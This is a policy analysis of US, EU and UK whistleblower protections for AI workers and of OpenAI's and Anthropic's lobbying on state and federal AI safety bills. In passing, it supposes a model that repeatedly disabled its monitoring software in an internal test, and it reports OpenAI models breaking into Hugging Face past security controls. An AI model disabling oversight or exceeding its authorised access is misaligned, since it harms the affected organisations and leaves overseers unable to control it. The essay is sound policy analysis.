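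The people who receive an employee's report need to understand it, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reported that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. LawAI says the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, so an employee could report through the correct channel and get no action.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. OpenAI does not promise monthly updates on safety concerns in its published policy, although it may handle SB 53 reports through a separate process. LawAI warns that companies may be able to identify who sent an anonymous report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

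A covered employee who sues for retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This would help an employee whose employer had mixed motives. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. LawAI calculates the financial penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. Damages in a lawsuit could exceed the retaliation penalty.

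### The amendments of September 2025

An earlier analysis published by the California Legislature described protection for contractors as well as employees. Early drafts of the bill would also have covered board members and corporate officers, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents and limited the dangers they could report.

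The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, had supported an early draft but told the newspaper that it found the change "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a particular problem would cause enough damage. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the internal channel and the duty to tell staff their rights but found shortcomings. *More on SB 53* argued instead that the provisions have "serious side-effects" and that California already had substantial protections for whistleblowers.

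Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower text. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the sponsors wanted to protect both the public and trade secrets. This is a reason to limit what people may disclose and to whom, but a weaker reason to exclude a contractor who reports a danger privately to the Attorney General, who must already consider trade secrets before passing the report on.

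Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff said he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The California State Assembly analysis listed Anthropic as a supporter and TechNet as opposed unless amended. None of this establishes who asked for the whistleblower changes.

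SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger resulting from a foreseeable risk, even if no one has been hurt. Contrary to what Rosenberg suggested, they don't have to prove that a catastrophe will happen; they need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Wiener was therefore right when he told the newspaper that protection applies "before or after" harm. The newspaper nonetheless reported that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, and a table in its article listed earlier reports as unprotected. It appears to have mistaken the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who counts as a covered employee, for a list of what those employees can report.

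He was less accurate when he said the protection for reporting lawful but dangerous practices was the first he was aware of. The Public Press found similar protection in federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and in California's own law on health care.

### New York's broader law

Before SB 53 existed, New York already protected people who reported dangers that broke no law. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* describes the statute as it has applied since January 2022. The statute covers current employees, former employees, and individual independent contractors. The permitted recipients of a report include Congress, state legislatures, and their individual members.

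The worker must reasonably believe that the employer's conduct breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The statute sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI says it can cover serious harm to a single person. New York's legislature widened the law considerably. Before the change, courts routinely dismissed claims if the violation had not endangered public health, according to a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System.

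The phrase "substantial and specific danger" also appears in the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it there for decades. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. A general fear that AI might one day threaten humanity would probably fail this test. A researcher who had seen a particular model help testers plan a biological attack would have a much stronger case. New York courts do not have to follow the federal decisions, but they may find them useful.

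Before reporting a problem to a public body, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix it. The worker can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring took the sort of step this rule requires. If New York law had covered them, they could then have approached a member of Congress if they reasonably believed that the problem posed a substantial and specific danger.

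Someone who suffers retaliation has two years to sue. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for wilful or malicious conduct, punitive damages. The law also covers attempts to harm a former employee's current or future employment, such as a threat to warn other companies against hiring them. It forbids an employer to "penalize" a former employee but doesn't specifically mention equity or lawsuits over confidentiality agreements, so a court would have to decide whether actions involving either count as retaliation.

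New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, relies on section 740 for whistleblower protection, according to the Public Press. Most people at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters cannot count on section 740, since a claim would probably need a real connection to New York.

### Securities and trade secret law

Federal securities law protects some AI employees, but mainly when they report wrongdoing against investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, including to a member of Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that the act also covers employees of those companies' contractors. A worker who reported that a company had lied to its shareholders about a safety test could have a claim, but one who reported only that the model was dangerous probably would not.

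The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds financial awards and stronger remedies. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, however, it has protected whistleblowers against retaliation only if they report to the SEC, so a letter to Congress is not enough. Rule 21F-17, which the OpenAI whistleblowers invoked in 2024, bans obstructing reports to the SEC. An agreement can violate the rule even if it has not silenced anyone, but the rule would not cover a letter about a state AI bill.

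Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for giving a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A member of Congress would probably count as an official.

The exception is for reporting a "violation of law", which may exclude some AI safety reports. It may protect a former employee who gives a senator a test result because it shows that the company illegally failed to report an incident, but it may not apply if the result shows only that a model the company can lawfully release is dangerous. The exception also does not cover disclosures to a newspaper, and it does not clearly prevent the company from suing for breach of contract.

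### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill numbered S. 1792, would close several of these gaps. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and four other senators from both parties. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, backed it in a statement from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), arguing that AI workers have "firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety".

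It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of three things:

- a security weakness through which someone could steal advanced AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would protect people who report to regulators, law enforcement, their managers or any member of Congress. It does not mention state legislators or governors. If Congress had passed it before August 2024, it would not clearly have protected Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter to California's leaders, even if the letter had included confidential evidence of danger.

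Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs. The worker could not sign these rights away, and a contract could not force them into arbitration. The bill would cover retaliation in the "terms and conditions of employment or post-employment", which would give former employees a better argument than section 1102.5 does.

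AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group, support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it. Writing for the two organisations, Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that whistleblowers would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that a company could use even a superficial response as a defence. The worry is reasonable because the bill does not define an appropriate response. But the bill protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so workers would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate.

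The bill also leaves out violations of state law. If a company broke only California's SB 53, an employee could not rely on the federal protection for reporting illegal acts, but might still qualify for protection by showing a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want to add AI-related state laws and let people report to state regulators and attorneys general.

Outside evaluators may have no protection either. A researcher at an independent organisation may test a model before release without being the developer's employee or contractor, and so fall outside the bill. This matters because evaluators can see whether a company reports their results selectively. Congress could solve the problem by covering anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement, as Gitau and colleagues propose.

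Double back pay would be worth much less if a court counted only salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures of about $557,000 for Anthropic engineers' median annual pay, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. They think workers could probably recover lost vested equity under the bill's present wording, but they consider the law on unvested equity unsettled and want the bill to cover both explicitly. They also ask for protection for people whose visas depend on their employer, since losing a job can mean having to leave the country.

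The bill does not protect people who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if reporting through other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They concede that this protection would be new in American whistleblower law. Their proposal excludes classified information, which reduces the danger of a mistaken leak, but much sensitive AI research is not classified.

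In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, with no action since its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

### Other routes through Congress

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them.

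Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it. As of 1 July, the Senate had not set a date to consider its defence bill, according to *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (Association of Old Crows, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues still described the amendment as a proposal on 20 August. Even if the Senate adopts the amendment, the House must accept it before it can become law.

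The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan proposal, also has whistleblower clauses. Sayidali and colleagues considered Grassley's bill the strongest of the federal proposals and wrote that the Act shares the bill's strengths "to an extent." Those strengths include protecting reports based on reasonable belief, allowing reports inside and outside the company, and barring agreements that force disputes into arbitration. In August 2026 the Act was still a draft and could change before a vote.

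Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI proposals. Some could affect whistleblowers without mentioning them. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, described Representative Suhas Subramanyam's effort, after the Hugging Face breach, to add language on containing AI models. If Congress made containment a legal duty, an employee who reported a failure to contain a model could point to a violation of federal law.

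If Congress preempted state AI laws without replacing them, employees would keep the right to report violations of laws "that no longer exist", as a coalition letter published in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) warned.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in specified fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable, applies the directive to breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can present some safety failures as breaches of the law. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has its own reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues call the world's first to specialise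 in AI.

The directive covers former workers, contractors, shareholders, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 leaves out relatives. California's section 1102.5 does protect an employee whose relative reports a violation, so SB 53's omission matters when the reported danger breaks no law. Unlike the American statutes, the directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example when official channels have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. It does not protect someone merely for disagreeing with a company's position on a bill, and it is uncertain whether it applies to someone who works only in California.

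In the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. A contract cannot prevent a protected disclosure, and courts have allowed former workers to claim for retaliation that happened after they left. Workers can take a concern to a member of Parliament only if it falls to one of the official bodies on a government list. An AI risk that no listed body handles might not qualify. Workers who go to the press must meet stricter conditions.

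### Four people and one test result

Suppose an AI company opposes a federal safety bill, and in a confidential internal test its new model repeatedly disabled the software monitoring it. Four people want to influence a US senator who will vote on the bill. One argues from public facts, and the other three each give the senator the test result. The table compares their legal positions if they worked in California or New York, and under S. 1792 if Congress passed it.

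| Person | California law | New York law | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee arguing from public facts | Whistleblower law hardly applies; a non-disparagement agreement is the main risk | Much the same, unless the letter also discloses an illegal or dangerous practice | Probably no protection for an opinion alone |
| Former employee disclosing the test result | Uncertain: the statutes do not clearly cover former employees, and the senator may not be a permitted recipient | Probably protected after telling the company, if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected if they reasonably believe that the company failed to respond appropriately |
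| Current engineer outside the safety team | Possible protection if the result suggests a violation; probably none for a lawful danger | Probably protected on the same conditions | Protected on the same condition |
| Contractor | Probably unprotected, though a long-term, full-time contractor might argue that they are really an employee | An individual contractor is probably protected on the same conditions | Protected on the same condition |

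The engineer's position in California would be stronger if the result suggested that the company had broken SB 53 and the engineer sent it to the Attorney General. The Attorney General's office is clearly a government agency, so the main doubt would be whether the company could call the result a trade secret. If the result revealed a danger but no violation of the law, the engineer would have to persuade a court that their job made them a covered employee.

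New York law treats a letter to a state legislator like one to a member of Congress, but S. 1792 does not list state legislators as recipients. If any of the three gave the result to a newspaper, none of the laws in the table would clearly protect them.

A former employee who discloses the confidential result could also be sued for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, a risk the table leaves out. Protection from retaliation does not always defeat such claims. S. 1792 would protect only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the company could argue that disclosing a trade secret was unlawful. The former employee could answer that the bill does not let a contract remove their rights, and that federal law allows confidential reports of suspected violations to officials. That answer is much stronger if the test result suggests that a law was broken than if it shows only a danger.

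## Company safety commitments compared with company lobbying

Anyone can check whether a company lobbies against its own safety promises, because the promises and many of its letters to officials are public. A former employee may know more about the company's reasons.

The companies made their main safety promises before the bills. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among seven companies that promised the White House to arrange internal and external testing of their models before release, and to protect unreleased models from theft. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same four companies and xAI were among those that promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Neither agreement included a penalty for breaking it.

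| Company | Voluntary promises | Bill and its main demand | What the company told officials or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | White House and Seoul commitments; Preparedness Framework | SB 1047: reasonable care, a binding safety protocol, annual audits | Opposed it and wanted federal rules instead |
| OpenAI | The same, plus the EU code of practice and federal testing | SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Asked California to accept EU or federal agreements as compliance |
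| OpenAI | The same | SB 3444: publish a protocol and a report in return for protection from liability | Supported the bill in April 2026, disavowed the liability shield in May |
| OpenAI | The same | SB 315: the SB 53 duties plus annual outside audits | Supported it |
| Anthropic | White House and Seoul commitments; Responsible Scaling Policy | SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then judged the amended bill probably beneficial |
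| Anthropic | The same | SB 53 | Supported it |
| Anthropic | The same | SB 3444 | Opposed it |
| Anthropic | The same | SB 315 | Supported it |
| Google | White House and Seoul commitments | SB 1047 | Raised concerns in a letter to Wiener |
| Meta | White House and Seoul commitments | SB 1047 | Warned that it would make California unfavourable to AI |
| xAI | Seoul commitments | SB 1047 | Its founder, Elon Musk, backed the bill in a post on X |

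ThePrint reported on the letters from Google and Meta to Wiener. The companies' positions on the later state bills are harder to trace, partly because trade groups often lobby for several companies at once. The evidence on xAI is even weaker, because Musk's post was not a letter to a legislator and he was then suing OpenAI, one of the bill's main opponents.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits. The licensing proposal went further than SB 1047, which required audits but no licence. OpenAI nevertheless opposed that bill in August 2024, mainly because it was a state law.

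By March 2025, top AI companies had shifted from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China, according to Axios (2025). That month, in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state rules. There was no federal legislation at the time (Insurance Journal, 2025). If the request had been granted and Congress had not passed a safety law, companies would have had fewer binding duties than before, which is difficult to reconcile with what Altman had told senators two years earlier.

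In July 2025 the Senate struck out the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and OpenAI turned to the states. PYMNTS called this a turnaround for a company that had long wanted a single federal framework to override state rules. On 11 August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it did either of two things:

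- sign a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet the EU's AI Act;
- make a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code. It had also committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to test its models for national security risks. If California had accepted the proposal, OpenAI could have complied with the state's law while doing little or nothing new.

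The two routes also differed in how much they required. Lehane said the EU code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. A testing agreement with CAISI would let federal experts examine a model, but it would not necessarily require the company to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the public. The EU code was one of the substitutes OpenAI offered California, but PYMNTS reported that the company had lobbied the European Commission to weaken parts of it.

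Lehane argued that federal and international bodies could carry out reviews that "a state simply cannot do", because some tests require secret information and national security expertise. This is a good reason to keep states from testing models for weapons risks, but SB 53, as enacted, did not require California to test any model. Lehane also wanted California to exempt smaller developers, and warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires environmental reviews of building projects.

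Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later. OpenAI lists it among the laws it has supported, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, called it a law the company had opposed. Neither description fits Lehane's letter well. He did not mention SB 53 by number or ask for a veto, but he proposed a change that would have removed much of the bill's effect on OpenAI.

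### The two Illinois bills

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have qualified only if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, published a transparency report and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

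A developer that had only been careless would therefore have kept its protection. California's SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, so the Illinois bill would have shielded companies from liability for the kind of failure that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the bill set the bar "very low", because a company engaged in highly dangerous activities is typically liable even when it is not at fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped lawmakers in other states write stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

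The bill also contained the two routes Lehane had proposed to Newsom. A developer with a similar protocol would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements or signed a testing agreement with a federal agency. The resemblance suggests that OpenAI's idea reached the bill's drafters, though it does not prove that OpenAI wrote any of it.

In April 2026, OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for OpenAI in favour of the bill and, according to Quartz (2026), warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". LawAI's Charlie Bullock called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

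OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield in May, after its staff and outsiders objected. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor" (reprinted in *It's just a bill*, Miller 2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the shield as an endorsement.

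The structure of the bill makes that explanation hard to accept. The bill required a published protocol and transparency report only as conditions for receiving the shield. The clauses recognising EU and federal agreements, which OpenAI had most reason to like, were also ways to qualify for it, so without the shield there would have been little left to support. OpenAI may have cared more about aligning state and federal rules than about immunity and misjudged how the bill would look, but its representatives supported a bill whose central provision was immunity.

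The state Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then OpenAI had joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a stronger bill that had begun as SB 3261. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously the following week, despite opposition from several trade groups, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety every year from 2028. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the company still writes most of the standard itself, because the audits confirm that companies comply with their own frameworks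 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore receive a good report.

### OpenAI's requests after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI at first wanted other states to go no further than Illinois. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) promoted what he called "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts their approach nationwide. He named three core elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned that going beyond them risked "policy creep", and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

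Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected the request to the company's own security failures. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security controls their models had bypassed, if the models had materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover such a break-in, and the proposal would fill that gap. It would require roughly what OpenAI had just done in disclosing its role.

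On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned, with common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. He also wanted developers to be required to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards worked. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, added a compulsory alignment test before deployment to this list, but Lehane's post mentioned such a test only as one OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before wider use inside the company.

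Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 creates registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 requires age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic genes, or the equipment for making them, to follow federal screening standards.

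By Lehane's own descriptions, only SB 1119 puts substantial new duties on a company like OpenAI. The other bills mainly concern auditors, assessors and gene-synthesis companies. Stanciuc reported that the announcement came a day after Newsom had signed two of the four bills, although OpenAI (2026) had written to the governor in support of SB 1119 on 28 August. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) saw the company's negotiations over California's chatbot rules as part of a new approach to state regulation. The law is nicknamed after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT.

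Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. A week later, he backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported only parts of the bill but had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Altman had proposed independent audits in principle more than three years earlier.

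### Anthropic's record

Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI to accept state law, but it also tried to soften the first major bill. In July 2024 it told California legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by an organisation whose sister group sponsored the bill, listed some of the changes it wanted:

- no penalties for breaking the safety rules unless the violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety;
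- no Frontier Model Division, the planned regulator;
- no duty on computing providers to check the identity of large customers;
- no references to perjury or criminal penalties.

Wiener's August amendments largely met these requests but kept the identity checks. Of the requests, the limit on fines is the most relevant to Anthropic's own promises. The company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to take precautions before a model caused any damage. The limit it requested meant that the state would often have to wait for damage, or an imminent threat, before fining a developer that had failed to take such precautions.

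On 21 August 2024, the day OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original bill and the version the company had suggested. The company believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this", and still found some parts concerning or ambiguous. This hedged judgement gave Newsom an argument for signing but put little pressure on him to do so.

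Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and publicly opposed SB 3444 in April 2026. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state and local governments, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic also backed SB 3261, which became SB 315, a month before OpenAI's change of position became public.

Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is some of the best evidence that a company's lobbying can match its safety claims, because the bill's legal shield would have protected Anthropic too. But Anthropic also markets itself as the more careful company, and Munis described the Illinois dispute as the latest round in its feud with OpenAI. Anthropic also gave up little by opposing the shield, since experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

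### What the laws added to existing practice

The state laws that the two companies came to support require many of the companies' existing practices. The laws go beyond those practices mainly on audits, deadlines and penalties.

| Requirement | Existing practice at OpenAI or Anthropic | What the law adds or would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Both companies already had one | SB 53 and SB 315 make large developers follow it; SB 315 also makes them publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
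| Publish risk assessments for new models | Both already released safety reports with major models | SB 315 requires a summary no later than deployment |
| Report serious incidents | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach itself | Reports to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Submit to independent review | OpenAI invited outside evaluators and set the scope of their work on the breach | SB 315 requires an annual compliance audit and a published, redacted report |
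| Let staff report concerns anonymously | OpenAI had a hotline; Anthropic had channels with confidentiality protections | SB 53 and SB 315 make an anonymous channel a legal duty for large developers |
| Avoid releasing a model that is too dangerous | Both promised this at Seoul, using thresholds they chose themselves | SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk; none of the three enacted laws requires an outside body to approve a release |

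Illinois also requires developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, SB 1047's maximum fines would have been ten times as high. But SB 315's penalties are easier to impose, because a company can incur them by skipping an audit or failing to publish a required document, even if nobody has been hurt.

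Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audits as the most important difference between Illinois and the other two states, neither of which requires them. New York's RAISE Act originally included third-party audits, but legislators removed them after industry opposition, according to the article Miller reprinted. OpenAI lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, and that record doesn't show which companies opposed the audits.

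### Leading the Future

The lobbying includes election spending as well as company letters. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that accuses OpenAI of lying about its role in the super PAC, put the Brockmans' share at about a third of the $75 million raised.

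The super PAC, Leading the Future, has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. In 2025 the two ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law to preempt state AI laws. Leading the Future also spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. By the time of Transformer's report, the super PAC and its affiliates had spent more than $18 million on campaign advertisements. It has supported candidates from both parties.

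OpenAI says that none of this represents the company. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which OpenAI published on 1 June 2026, stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC or political candidate and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. OpenAI also wrote that it did not direct Leading the Future's activities or "have visibility into their operations", and that groups campaigning on AI should not use tactics such as astroturfing (disguising an organised campaign as ordinary public opinion). Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

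Transformer has reported evidence against the claim of independence. Lehane was among those who advised on setting up Leading the Future, and people in AI policy circles believe he picked one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. In May 2026, Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, wrote in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat.

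Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was starting but had no current involvement. It also said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer's messages are significant because he ran part of the operation and had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's role. But they do not prove that OpenAI paid for anything, because he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman and, by his own account, he did not deal with the funders. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI left Lehane's early role out of its June statement, although readers needed to know about it to judge how separate the two organisations were.

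The super PAC's positions have since moved closer to OpenAI's. Build American AI announced its support for SB 315 on 28 May, but only after the bill had passed the House, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. It still had reservations about the audits, which it said could become "politicized or ineffective" if run by officials without enough expertise, according to Gizmodo. Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against its sponsor. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both laws. The change may reflect OpenAI's influence, or a wish to avoid fighting popular laws that had already passed.

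### Why the promises and the lobbying diverge

Saunders and Kokotajlo thought in 2024 that OpenAI had not been sincere. If they were right, the company would probably praise regulation in general but resist any bill likely to bind it. Its record through April 2026 largely fits this pattern, including its opposition to SB 1047 and its support for a liability shield in Illinois. Its endorsement of SB 315 fits less well, because it came before the House vote and the bill added audits that neither California nor New York had required. Much of OpenAI's other support carried little risk, as with the four California bills that had already passed the legislature. The FRONTIER Act is a better test, because Congress was still considering it when OpenAI backed its audits, and the company could either help pass them or quietly lobby to weaken them.

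A company may also mean its promises but not want a court to enforce them, because it can revise a promise when the technology changes or the original wording proves unworkable. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 support this explanation, because Anthropic was open to state regulation but still wanted to limit enforcement before harm occurred. OpenAI's record also fits, since it opposed a bill that would have let courts judge whether it had taken reasonable care, then accepted laws that mostly hold it to standards it writes and can change. This may be the best explanation of which bills the companies accepted, but it is an inference from the pattern, since OpenAI did not object to SB 1047's enforcement provisions in its letter.

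OpenAI's stated reason has always been that it prefers one national rule. It made this argument in 2024, in its testimony for SB 3444 and in its requests of September 2026, and this consistency counts in its favour. A national rule could also spare companies from preparing different reports for every state. But the preference does not explain why OpenAI supported SB 315, which made state laws less uniform by adding audits in Illinois alone. The preference also does not establish how strict OpenAI wanted the national rule to be. A strict federal law could provide uniformity, but so could one that cancelled state laws and put little in their place, and OpenAI's March 2025 request to the White House was compatible with the weaker law.

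Competition could lead a company to support or oppose regulation. Lehane told Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their US rivals. But a Chinese company that ignores California might ignore Congress too, so this is more an argument against strict rules in general than against state rules. The Illinois law also uses the same size thresholds for every large developer, so OpenAI has little reason to fear a disadvantage against Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

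Stanciuc raised the opposite possibility, observing that a company asking for regulation is "usually asking to be regulated in a particular way". OpenAI had already strengthened its monitoring when it called for mandatory monitoring, so a rival that had not would have more work to do. Lehane tried to answer the worry about smaller competitors by limiting his proposals to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. OpenAI's proposals would look the same whether it wanted other large companies to adopt a safeguard it had learned it needed or to take on a burden it had already taken on itself.

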